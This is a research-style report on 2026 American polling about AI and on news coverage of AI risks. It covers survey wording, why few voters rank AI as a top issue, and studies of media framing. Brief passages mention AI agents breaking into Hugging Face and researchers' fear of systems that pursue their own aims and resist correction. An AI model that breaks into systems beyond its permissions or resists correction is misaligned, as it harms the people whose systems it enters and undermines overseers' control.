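The measured level of worry depends heavily on whether people can choose a middle answer. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 52% said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 39% gave a negative answer. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos polled a probability sample of 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October 2026, and nearly everyone took a side. In that poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The 18-point difference in negative answers is therefore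 weak evidence that opinion changed between the two polls.

Worry about jobs is probably a large part of why young adults have become more negative about AI. McClain and Park report that 73% of adults under 30 now expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Gallup asked the same age group about the next ten years and found a rise from 62% to 75% in a single year. But young people don't stand out on every question. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 35% of Generation Z (born from 1997 to 2008) were very concerned about AI in general, compared with 39% of baby boomers.

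People of all ages worry more about the country than about themselves. In that poll, 70% expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. Eom and colleagues found the same pattern for risk in general, with 49% expecting AI to be very or extremely risky for society and 24% expecting that for themselves.

In surveys, neither ignorance nor knowledge of AI fully explains worry about it. Of the people who told Quinnipiac they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The groups contain only about 200 and 265 people, but the 19-point gap is too large to be chance. The first group was also far more excited about AI (44% against 12%), so people who feel they know the subject seem to be both more worried and more excited. In June 2025, YouGov (2025) found that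 51% of people who use AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 27% a negative one, while 47% of all Americans expected a negative effect. People who like AI are also more likely to use it, so using it may not be what makes them hopeful.

These trends don't show what people in other countries think. The British survey that O'Donovan and colleagues drew on dates from 2023 and used different questions, so it can't show whether the British worry less than Americans.

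### Why polls on extinction disagree

Depending on the poll, between about a quarter and three-quarters of Americans fear that AI could end humanity. YouGov has asked the same question several times, beginning with a very large poll of 20,810 adults in 2023, which YouGov describes in an article on AI and other threats. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked in October 2025 how likely AI was to destroy humanity. In 2026, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on 3,008 registered voters, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) on 2,064 adults whom the firm Public First surveyed for Politico. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, adds a poll of 1,202 people. (The sample size comes from a Turkish newspaper article, Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe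 duyuyor*.)

| Poll | Date | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth | 46% |
| YouGov | June 2025 | The same | 43% |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | Very or somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity someday | 53% |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
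| Politico/Public First | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October 2026 | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

The same person could count as afraid of AI in one poll and not in another without changing her mind. Suppose she puts the chance of extinction at 10%, the median among researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey. She could honestly tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, and tell Public First that the risk is at least moderate. She would have to tell Jain's pollsters that extinction is not likely, because she thinks it probably won't happen. Whether she tells Ipsos that the risk is "high" depends on what she compares it with, since 10% is high for a plane crash and low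 for rain.

Quinnipiac's wording is the easiest to agree with because respondents only have to be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" survival. YouGov also asks about concern, but about AI actually ending the human race. For the other questions, respondents must judge how likely or how large the danger is, so someone who worries about remote dangers could still say no.

The totals also depend on which answers the pollster adds together. Public First's 63% consists of 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Without the last group the total is 37%, close to the 33% who chose "high risk" in the ABC poll. About a third of Americans pick a strong answer when they can grade the risk, but the answers don't show what probability they have in mind.

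The type of sample explains less than one might expect. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, but Quinnipiac and Ipsos both use probability samples, and their results, published within weeks of each other, differ by 40 points. Quinnipiac's use of live telephone interviewers may account for some of that difference, but hardly most of it. The gap between Jain's 27% and Yahoo/YouGov's 53% is harder to explain because both asked about likelihood. Possible reasons are that registered voters differ from adults in general and that "someday" sets no time limit on extinction. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster would have to ask one random half of a sample one of these questions and the other half another.

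YouGov's polls show no steady rise in the fear that AI will end humanity between 2023 and mid-2025. The share who were worried was 46% in 2023, 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while concern among conservatives stayed at about 45%. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

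Many Americans worry that AI could cause human extinction, but in YouGov's 2023 polling, at least four other possible causes worried more of them. When YouGov asked early in 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned, about the same share as had been concerned about AI the year before. Some people may express concern about the end of humanity whenever a pollster raises it.

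### What people fear most

In the ABC poll, fewer respondents saw a high risk of extinction than of any other danger listed. AI hacking secure computer systems ranked highest (73%), followed by the loss of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%) and greater economic inequality (54%). Respondents were much less sure of the benefits. Only 34% saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier, about as many as saw a high risk of extinction.

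How people's worries about AI rank depends on which ones a survey lists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's expected effects in 13 areas. Personal privacy and data security came out worst, with 69% expecting a negative effect, followed by children's safety online and jobs. Medical research was the only area in which more people expected good than harm. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes (faked video and audio), but only 16% about the end of the human race. Across all three surveys, people worry most about harms they have already encountered or can easily picture.

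Safety researchers put more weight on less familiar and much larger dangers, above all that people could lose control of advanced systems. One item on the ABC list, losing the ability to decide without AI, sounds similar but describes a person who can no longer choose a school or write a letter without asking a chatbot. The researchers fear a system that pursues its own aims and resists correction, which could happen even if everyone still made their own decisions well. The 62% therefore shouldn't count as support for the researchers' main worry.

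The concerns of the public and researchers overlap most on hacking. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face three months before the ABC poll, and a system that can break into other computers is also harder to contain. But ABC's question didn't specify whether the AI acts alone or a criminal directs it, and most people seem to fear the criminal more. When Quinnipiac asked in September which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Researchers worry about misuse too, so the two groups differ in emphasis.

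## Why do so few people rank AI among the most important problems?

Most Americans worry about AI, but very few name it as the country's biggest problem. When pollsters asked people to rank issues in 2026, AI usually came in the lower half. The share who gave it at least some weight ranged from 1% to more than half, mainly because the questions differed. The best-supported explanation for the low rank is that more immediate problems take up people's attention. Several other explanations come from psychology, but most of the evidence for them concerns climate change or other risks rather than AI.

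### How AI ranks against other issues

Gallup regularly asks Americans "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the replies into categories. The category closest to AI is "advancement of computers/technology", which could also include complaints about phones or social media. According to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1% of the replies in September 2026 fell into that category, while 30% of people named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. The technology category never rose above 1% between January and September.

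Such small percentages represent very few people. In July, Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone, and less than 0.5% of them, or fewer than six, gave an answer in the technology category. The share reached 1% in August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. But this doesn't show that the break-in made AI more salient, because a handful of extra mentions would produce that change and the share had already been 1% in April.

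In May, before the midterm elections, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in closely fought districts to pick one top priority for Congress from a list, and 1% picked AI. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their vote. AI came last with 1%, according to the firm's founder, Brent Buchanan, quoted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

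The figures are much higher when people can call several issues important. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 35% of 1,119 adults counted AI among the most important issues.

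The largest survey was the AP Voter Poll, which questioned more than 100,000 voters for the Associated Press and six television companies. About a quarter called AI a "crucial" factor in their vote, according to *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), by CBS News, one of the poll's sponsors, reports that AI data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, were a major factor for over half of voters.

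| Poll (2026) | What people did | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | Named the most important problem in their own words | 1% (all technology) | Government 30% |
| Navigator Research, May | Picked one top priority for Congress from a list | 1% | Government corruption 15% |
| Cygnal, November | Said what drove their vote | 1% | AI came last |
| AP Voter Poll, October–November | Called it a "crucial" factor in their vote | About 25% | High prices about 50% |
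| AP-NORC, October | Counted it among the most important issues | 35% | Economy 85% |
| Pew Research Center, October | Called it very important to their vote | 44% | Economy 84% |
| CBS News, November | Called AI data centres a major factor in their vote | Over 50% | Cost of living about 90% |

AI's relative rank among the issues varies much less than the percentages do. It came 11th of 16 in Pew's list, about two-thirds of the way down. In polling before the midterms by Blue Rose Research, a firm led by the Democratic analyst David Shor, it came 29th of 39, about three-quarters of the way down, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*.

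In Blue Rose's ranking, AI had risen more in importance over the past year than any other issue, and had passed guns, climate change, child care, petrol prices and abortion. Answers to Gallup's question show no comparable rise. Both results can be right, because an issue can overtake many others lower down a long list without becoming anyone's first choice. The method also affects how petrol prices rank. They were below AI in Blue Rose's list, but from March to September 2% to 4% of people named fuel prices to Gallup, more than named technology in any month.

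### How one public can give both 1% and more than half

Putting AI on a list, as some pollsters do and Gallup doesn't, isn't enough to make it look important, so this difference can't fully explain the gap. Only 1% of likely voters picked AI from Navigator's list, and Cygnal got the same figure.

The number of issues a person can choose matters far more. Navigator let respondents choose only one, which pushed almost every issue close to zero, including housing (1%) and the conflict with Iran (2%), even though the United States had gone to war there three months earlier. In the AP-NORC poll, where people could choose many issues, 64% included the Iran war and 35% included AI. Pew asked registered voters about each of 16 issues separately. The percentages who called each issue "very important" add up to 823%, so the average voter gave that rating to about eight issues. Fewer than half gave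 it to AI, and even the lowest-ranked issue got 23%.

Gallup also accepts more than one answer, but people seldom give many. Its September percentages add up to 133%, an average of about 1.3 answers per person. An issue that most people would rank fifth could score 80% on a question like Pew's and almost nothing on Gallup's.

The rest of the gap in the election polls comes from how strongly voters had to feel about AI to be counted. "Crucial" is a stronger word than "major", and many people who wouldn't say that AI decided their vote would agree that it played a large part. About nine in ten voters said that the cost of living played a large part in theirs.

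Combining AI with data centres probably raises the figure too. The AP names only AI as the factor, while CBS refers to AI data centers, so the question seems to have covered both. Someone worried only about a data centre's effect on their water supply could then count as a voter moved by AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes a survey in which researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their opposition to data centres in their own words. About 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry.

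The two subjects are still connected. CBS found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good tend to oppose local data centres. But Pew got 44% by asking about AI without mentioning data centres, so combining the two can't be the main reason AI gets such high figures in election polls.

Gallup's other categories may also include some worries about AI. A graduate who can't find work because firms now use chatbots might say "jobs", and a family whose electricity bill rose after a data centre opened nearby might say "the cost of living". But only 1% of people named unemployment or jobs in September, so even if all of them had AI in mind, the total for AI would be about 2%. The broader economic categories could include more, since 11% named the economy in general. Still, these uncounted worries probably don't change the result much, because Navigator and Cygnal both offered AI as a separate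 option and hardly anyone chose it.

The word "today" in Gallup's question may lower AI's score in another way. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien pointed out in 2005 that the "most important problem" question mixes up how important an issue is to people with how much of a problem it is at present. Someone who thinks AI has done little damage so far but could do enormous damage in ten years could still name inflation. Gallup's 1% therefore means that very few Americans see AI as the worst thing happening to the country now, not that the other 99% think it is unimportant.

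### Competition from nearer problems

The "finite pool of worry" theory may help explain why. It holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when one danger troubles them more, others trouble them less. The idea is usually traced to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer's work in 1991, and Elke Weber, a psychologist who studies environmental decisions, applied it to climate change in 2006. If the theory applies to AI, a voter anxious about rent and petrol would have little worry left for a technology that hasn't yet harmed her.

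Worry about AI did not fall in 2026 as worry about the economy rose, which contradicts the idea that one displaces the other. Energy prices jumped after the war with Iran began in February, and the share of Americans who named an economic problem to Gallup rose from 25% that month to 37% in May. Pew's measure of concern about AI was still slightly higher in June than a year earlier.

Research on the pandemic suggests a better version of the theory. In a 2023 study of Covid-19 and climate change, Matthew Sisco and colleagues found that worry about the pandemic did not reduce worry about the climate, but attention to the climate fell as attention to the pandemic rose. People can apparently worry about many things at once but think and talk about only a few. That matches the polls on AI, which show high concern but very low salience, though the study wasn't about AI.

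Gallup's older results show the same split. Between early March and the first half of April 2020, as Covid-19 shut down much of the country, the share of Americans who rated economic conditions as poor jumped from 11% to 39%. But the share who named an economic problem as the country's most important stayed at 13%, presumably because the pandemic came to mind first.

Most US voters had more pressing concerns than AI in 2026. *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken just before the midterms, in which 48% of registered voters called the cost of living the top issue for their vote, 26% chose democratic norms and 13% chose immigration. That left at most 13% for all other issues combined, including AI.

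But competition can't be the whole explanation, since AI doesn't seem to gain when people mention other major problems less. From June to July 2026, mentions of economic problems fell by eight points in Gallup's series, but mentions of technology stayed below 0.5%. People turned instead to subjects such as healthcare, race relations and national unity. Every low-ranked issue is outranked by others, so competition alone doesn't explain why AI ranks below so many of them.

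### Distance and lack of experience

One possible reason is that AI seems far away. Psychologists use the term "psychological distance" for how remote something feels, which depends on when and where it happens, whom it affects and how certain it is. Remote things seem abstract, and abstract dangers produce less emotion than concrete ones. In a 2012 survey by Alexa Spence, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon, British people who saw climate change as closer to them tended to be more concerned about it. This is a correlation, so concern could also make a danger feel closer.

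Weber's 2006 article offers a more specific mechanism. Experiencing a risk affects people's feelings more than learning about it from descriptions, such as statistics or warnings, and most people have never experienced a rare or future disaster. Her example was global warming, but the argument applies easily to AI. Someone who has used a chatbot a hundred times to write letters, without anything terrible happening, knows about loss of control only from descriptions such as scientists' warnings.

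The direct evidence about AI is thinner, though it points the same way. People expect AI to harm society more than themselves, and far more workers expect AI to reduce the number of jobs overall than expect to lose their own. Gallup's *The World’s Most Important Problem* (2026), a study of 107 countries, concludes that daily experience shapes what people name as their country's main problem more strongly than outside indicators do. The most common answers were the economy, work, governance and safety. This finding is about problems in general, but it would make people less likely to name AI wherever they haven't yet felt its effects.

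Data centres partly test the distance explanation, because they bring AI physically close. If distance were the main obstacle, voters should consider data centres much more important than AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 42% of registered voters called limiting data centre construction very important or the most important issue, almost the same as the 44% who called AI very important in Pew's poll. This similarity doesn't support the explanation, although the two questions used different scales and most voters don't live next to a planned site.

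A bigger difficulty is that voters rank democracy highly, so an issue evidently doesn't have to affect people's daily lives to rank near the top. The "future of democracy" is highly abstract, yet 73% of registered voters told Pew it was very important to their vote, second only to the economy. CBS News (2026) found that the state of democracy also came second when voters in the exit poll had to choose one issue from a list.

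Party conflict may explain the difference. Politicians argued about democracy throughout 2026, so voters heard about it constantly and knew which side they were on. AI divided the parties less clearly. Democratic voters were more likely than Republican voters to call it very important (54% against 34%), but that 20-point gap is much smaller than the 51-point gap on environment and climate policy. Mills reports that Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, told a Newsweek event that Democratic and Republican areas hardly differed in their votes on data centres. When voters in both parties agree on an issue, their position may win a local ballot easily, but the issue may still have little effect on which candidate they prefer.

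The psychologist Paul Slovic's research also shows that dreading a hazard is different from making it a priority. *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes studies in which people rated dozens of hazards. Two qualities, dread and how unknown the hazard was, explained much of how people saw them. Dread was high for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic or unfair. Unknown hazards were new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. The more dread a hazard caused, the more people wanted strict regulation.

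Nuclear power scored high on both qualities, and advanced AI probably would too. Slovic's findings could help explain why people want rules for AI, but he asked about one hazard at a time, not how it ranked among national problems. Despite its high scores, nuclear power has no category of its own in Gallup's 2026 results.

### Difficulty in noticing fast progress

People may also rank AI low because they underestimate how quickly it is changing. Suppose an AI system's ability doubles every six months. It goes from 1 to 2 in the first half-year, and reaches 16 by the end of the second year. Someone who assumes each half-year will add as much as the first would expect it to reach only 5. In experiments published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series of numbers that grew this way, presented as a pollution index, and asked them to continue it. Most guessed far too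 low.

Light users also have no reason to suspect that AI has changed. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes got good answers last year and gets good answers this year. Most of the improvement is in tasks they never give it, such as programming for hours without help. Because AI doesn't seem to be changing, they can easily put off worrying about it.

Some evidence about AI itself supports the first half of this argument. The public expects slower progress than experts do, and about half of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they had expected. But those Americans have noticed the speed, and there are many times more of them than the 1% who name technology as the top problem, so noticing is clearly not enough to make most people rank it first.

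Using AI more doesn't reliably make people more alarmed. YouGov found that weekly users of AI tools were more hopeful than the general public, so the people who see the most progress might rank AI even lower as a problem. A pollster could test this by asking the same people how they use AI, how fast they think it is improving and what they consider the country's main problem. Without such a survey, it is only a plausible guess that light users rank AI low because they can't see its progress.

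### Disagreement among experts

When experts contradict each other in public, people who can't judge the arguments may decide to wait. Research on climate change gives this idea a good deal of support. In a 2015 experiment, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told some Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. These people then gave higher estimates of the scientists' agreement, which the researchers linked to slightly more belief in climate change, worry about it and support for action. If agreement has that effect, visible disagreement could have the opposite one.

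Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. A voter who hears one famous scientist predict extinction and another dismiss the idea gets no clear guidance. There is less disagreement about nearer harms, since researchers and the public worry about false information to a similar degree. Expert disagreement about extinction therefore can't explain why so few people name those nearer harms as the top problem.

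Climate change also shows the limits of this explanation. Climate scientists have agreed on the main facts for decades, but only 1% of Americans named the environment, pollution or climate change to Gallup in September 2026, the same share as named technology. On Pew's list, environment and climate policy came two places below AI. Expert agreement may make people more concerned, but it doesn't guarantee a high rank, so AI could stay near the bottom of Gallup's table even if every AI researcher agreed that the danger was serious.

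### A sense that nothing can be done

Some people may avoid thinking about AI because they feel powerless. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992 that people who receive a frightening message try to reduce the danger if they believe something can be done about it, and otherwise try to reduce their fear, for example by ignoring or denying the danger. She developed the theory from research on health warnings, and later writers applied it to climate change.

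The evidence that people feel powerless about AI is mostly anecdotal. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in several states in 2026, told the Newsweek event that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI had done, but felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". He was describing conversations in places where he worked, not a sample of voters, and the people who felt this way were evidently willing to complain about it.

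The polls suggest frustration with the government more than resignation. Nearly four in five people told Blue Rose Research they were concerned about the government not having a plan to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI. That worry makes sense only if they think a plan could help. When Cygnal asked voters after the election which industries the Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, even though almost none had voted mainly because of AI.

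Some people who worry about AI may blame the government and so answer Gallup's question with "the government". That was the most common answer in September, at 30%. Nobody knows how many of those people had AI in mind, but probably few did, because voters had many other complaints about the government.

A simpler version of the explanation is that politicians have no remedy to offer. When asked how policymakers could respond to workers' fears, Mamo said he didn't think anyone had a robust set of answers yet. A candidate with no remedy has little reason to raise the problem, so voters get no chance to vote for a remedy. Data centres had an obvious remedy, since a town can refuse to have one, and some candidates in Ohio and Texas made data centres central to their campaigns. This fits the theory that people give priority to problems they think someone can solve, but it could equally mean that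 voters care more about their water and electricity than about AI.

### Does AI fit the issue-attention cycle?

A low rank need not be permanent. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to many problems goes through a cycle of five stages:

1. In the **pre-problem stage**, a problem exists and experts are alarmed, but most people pay no attention.
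2. In the stage of **alarmed discovery**, dramatic events make the public notice the problem, and people are confident that society can solve it quickly.
3. People then **realise the cost** of solving it, in money and in giving up things that many of them enjoy.
4. **Interest declines** as some people get discouraged, others feel threatened and others become bored, and a new problem takes its place.
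5. In the **post-problem stage**, attention is low again, with occasional revivals, but the laws and agencies created earlier often remain.

AI fits the beginning of Downs's account. Before ChatGPT, few people other than specialists were discussing the dangers. Concern then jumped in Pew's polls in the months after the chatbot's release. But Downs's second stage also includes a burst of confidence that the problem will soon be solved. The public shows little sign of that confidence, since most people fear the government has no plan.

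The decline hasn't happened either. In June 2026, concern was at the same level as in 2023, and Blue Rose found that AI was still gaining importance. The kind of salience Gallup measures never rose, so it couldn't decline. AI could be late in the first stage, when unease is widespread but the public hasn't really discovered the problem yet, or it could be an issue that never goes through the cycle.

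Downs named three features of problems that gain public attention and then lose it. A minority suffers from them much more than most people do. The suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. The problems also aren't exciting, or no longer are, so the news media lose interest. AI seems to have the first two features, since the people who have lost work to it are still a minority and many others find it useful or profitable. It lacks the third, because new models, rogue agents and disputes between billionaires give reporters plenty to cover.

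Downs also expected interest in the environment to decline more slowly than usual, and some of his reasons apply to AI. One was that people could blame pollution on a small group of rich and powerful villains, and another was that it threatened nearly everyone. People already cast technology companies as the villains of AI, but most Americans don't yet feel that AI threatens them personally.

The cycle is better at describing the past than predicting the future. Downs gave no length for any stage, so someone can almost always find a stage that fits the present. His model is still useful as a reminder that a dramatic event can change the ranking suddenly. Between early September and October 2001, the share of Americans who named an economic problem to Gallup fell from 39% to 20%, because the terrorist attacks of 11 September had given them another problem to name. By early January 2002, it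 had risen back to 33%. A severe enough AI disaster could displace concern about prices in the same way, and the effect might fade just as fast.

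## What do the news media tell people about advanced AI?

The news media mostly present AI as a present-day technology that affects jobs, elections, privacy and business. Advanced AI and its most extreme risks get little coverage. Among 42,853 articles on AI from 27 countries, fewer than 3% mentioned an existential risk. That count ends in October 2024, so it doesn't include coverage of the warnings and incidents of 2026. Coverage of AI surged after the release of ChatGPT, and public concern rose at about the same time, but the timing alone doesn't show that the coverage caused the concern.

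### How much AI news people see

Most Americans regularly see news about AI. In a survey of 1,000 US adults in early June, 68% said they had seen news about AI at least weekly in the past month, including 23% who had seen it several times a day. Only 12% said they had seen none (Verasight, *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 2026). These figures rely on people's memories and don't distinguish scrolling past a headline from reading a long investigation. The news could also have been about anything from a chipmaker's share price to an AI system that broke into a company.

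*Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) counted the articles with AI as a main subject in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from 2010 to 2024. It found very few before 2016. The number then climbed to a peak in 2019, fell for a few years and rose sharply in 2023. *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, an article on the American news site SAN, notes that AI outpaced other big technology stories such as cryptocurrency.

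Researchers know more about written news than about television, podcasts or film. Deng and Ahmed, in *Perceptions and paradigms*, say that most studies look at traditional outlets and neglect social media. They examined news reports about AI that were trending on social media, but their study is qualitative, so it describes how the reports framed AI rather than how common each frame was. The evidence on fiction is indirect. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024), in *Artists or art thieves*, surveyed 1,035 Americans about AI image generators and found that their views of these programs were related to how much science fiction they watched and how much technology news they followed. But people who already like technology may seek out both, so the survey doesn't show that watching science fiction changes people's views.

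### Which risks the news covers

The most detailed counts of AI risks in the news come from two studies by the same team. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) searched a database of online news for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that used any of 41 terms related to AI. It then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find and summarise the harms in each article. GPT-4o found at least one harm in 16,312 articles, 38% of the total. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

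| Type of risk | Examples | Share of articles reporting a harm | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, faked election news | 50.6% | 19% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% | 13% |
| Cognitive | Relying too much on AI, losing human contact | 14.2% | 5% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, help with making weapons | 8.3% | 3% |
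| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% | 3% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% | 1% |

The percentages overlap because one article can report several harms. Articles were about seven times as likely to report a societal harm as an existential one, even though the existential category includes AI systems that work against human interests or start a war, as well as extinction.

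GPT-4o often sorted the harms differently from the researchers. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its picks that are right, averaged 0.60 across all categories. The researchers therefore reported only the six categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the cases they had found. Even in some of these, more than a third of its picks didn't match the researchers' own, though many of the mismatched picks fell in another plausible category. Errors of this size can't explain the difference between 51% and 7%, but the 7% could be a few points off.

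The sample also has gaps. The team could retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles it wanted, largely because of paywalls, and had none from Latin America. Existential risks appeared in 9.0% of European articles on harms and 6.7% of North American ones. But the European figure covers only outlets that publish in English, so it is a poor guide to what people read in France or Germany.

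News coverage has probably changed since these articles appeared. Hardly any of them mentioned environmental harm, but AI data centres mattered to many US voters by the 2026 midterm elections. Coverage of advanced AI may have changed just as much.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used the same database and period in their other study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, to compare six countries. They sorted the harms reported in 12,385 articles into seven categories from a risk list compiled at MIT. Socioeconomic and environmental harms were the most common category in the United States (37% of articles) and South Africa (45%). Deliberate misuse, such as fraud, cyberattacks and propaganda, was the most common in the United Kingdom, India, Australia and Israel.

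About 20% of the US articles fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". This is consistent with the 7% for existential risk, because the category also covers chatbots that make mistakes and systems whose decisions nobody can explain. GPT-4o did much better with these categories, with an F1 score of 0.90 on 300 harms that the researchers had sorted by hand. But the two studies drew on the same database for the same years, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

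The team also compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

| Type of risk | All US outlets | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Deliberate misuse | 31% | 36% | 43% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20% | 25% | 36% |
| Misinformation | 20% | 22% | 21% |

Left-wing and right-wing outlets often gave opposite accounts of the same type of risk. On discrimination, left-wing outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turn down applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police arrested because of a faulty face-recognition match. Right-wing outlets reported that chatbots are biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour. On misuse, each side feared that the other would use AI to spread its views. Readers of both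 kinds of outlet could conclude that AI is unfair but disagree about whom it harms.

Right-wing outlets also paid more attention to extinction. When they covered AI safety, they focused on systems powerful enough to destroy humanity, while left-wing outlets focused on systems that don't work well enough. The 27-country study found a similar but small difference, with existential risks appearing in 9.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8% of articles from left-wing ones. The "right" group in the US sample, which consists of sites such as Hot Air and the Daily Caller, supplied only about 6% of the articles. More than half came from outlets rated slightly left of centre, such as the Washington Post and CNBC, so the table mainly describes the political edges of the US media.

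### Who speaks in AI news

Companies have long played a large part in AI news. In 2018, *An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard, analysed eight months of coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on new products, announcements and initiatives from industry, according to the Reuters Institute's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. It also says that 33% of articles relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. A later Reuters Institute article, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, gives the 33% as a share of the people and organisations cited, not of articles, but industry is the most common source on either reading.

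Newer research finds a bigger role for scientists in news coverage of AI. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker studied 1,588 articles from eight newspapers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Switzerland. The articles ran from November 2020 to mid-November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Coders recorded each interpretation of AI and who offered it. Journalists supplied 63% of the interpretations, people from business 13%, scientists 12% and politicians 3%. Campaigners and ordinary citizens supplied very few.

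The same study shows that results depend on the method. When software analysed the articles, politicians came first, with 33% of the voices. The software counted people who were the subject of a sentence, whether or not the journalist was reporting their views. The coders and the software also disagreed about whether articles on progress and the economy were mostly positive or mostly negative. The coders found more positive interpretations, and Zai and colleagues attribute the difference to the software's poor handling of context. GPT-4o handles context better than the older software they used, but the risk counts also depend on a machine's reading of the articles.

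An article's tone is closely related to whom it quotes. Vicsek and colleagues also had three graduate students read 208 articles on AI that the same three American newspapers published between July 2021 and June 2022.

| The article quotes someone who is | Number of articles | Mostly about benefits | Mostly about costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working for a company | 155 | 51% | 30% |
| An expert outside companies | 134 | 43% | 34% |
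| A politician or official | 35 | 14% | 63% |
| A former company employee | 32 | 31% | 56% |
| An activist | 8 | 13% | 88% |

The contrast is sharper for people with a stake in the product under discussion, including university researchers who helped to develop it. Of the articles that quoted only such people, 71% were mostly about benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted none of them. The quotations didn't necessarily cause the difference, since a reporter covering a product launch is likely to call the company, and one investigating a biased algorithm is likely to call its critics. Journalists also pushed back themselves, and 21% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake gave more weight to drawbacks than to benefits.

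Companies still featured heavily in news about AI after ChatGPT appeared. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* looked at New York Times articles from early 2024 and criticised their focus on people who work for technology companies, especially as quoted sources. However, a study of leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023 found their coverage of AI more nuanced and critical than many had assumed, according to a summary in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*.

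Counting industry sources is no longer a good way to judge whether the news plays down the risks of AI, because those sources don't always reassure readers. An article that quoted only the company heads who called for slower AI development in September 2026 would be "industry-led" by the 2018 study's definition, but far more alarming than an article about a new product.

### Do the media exaggerate catastrophe or neglect it?

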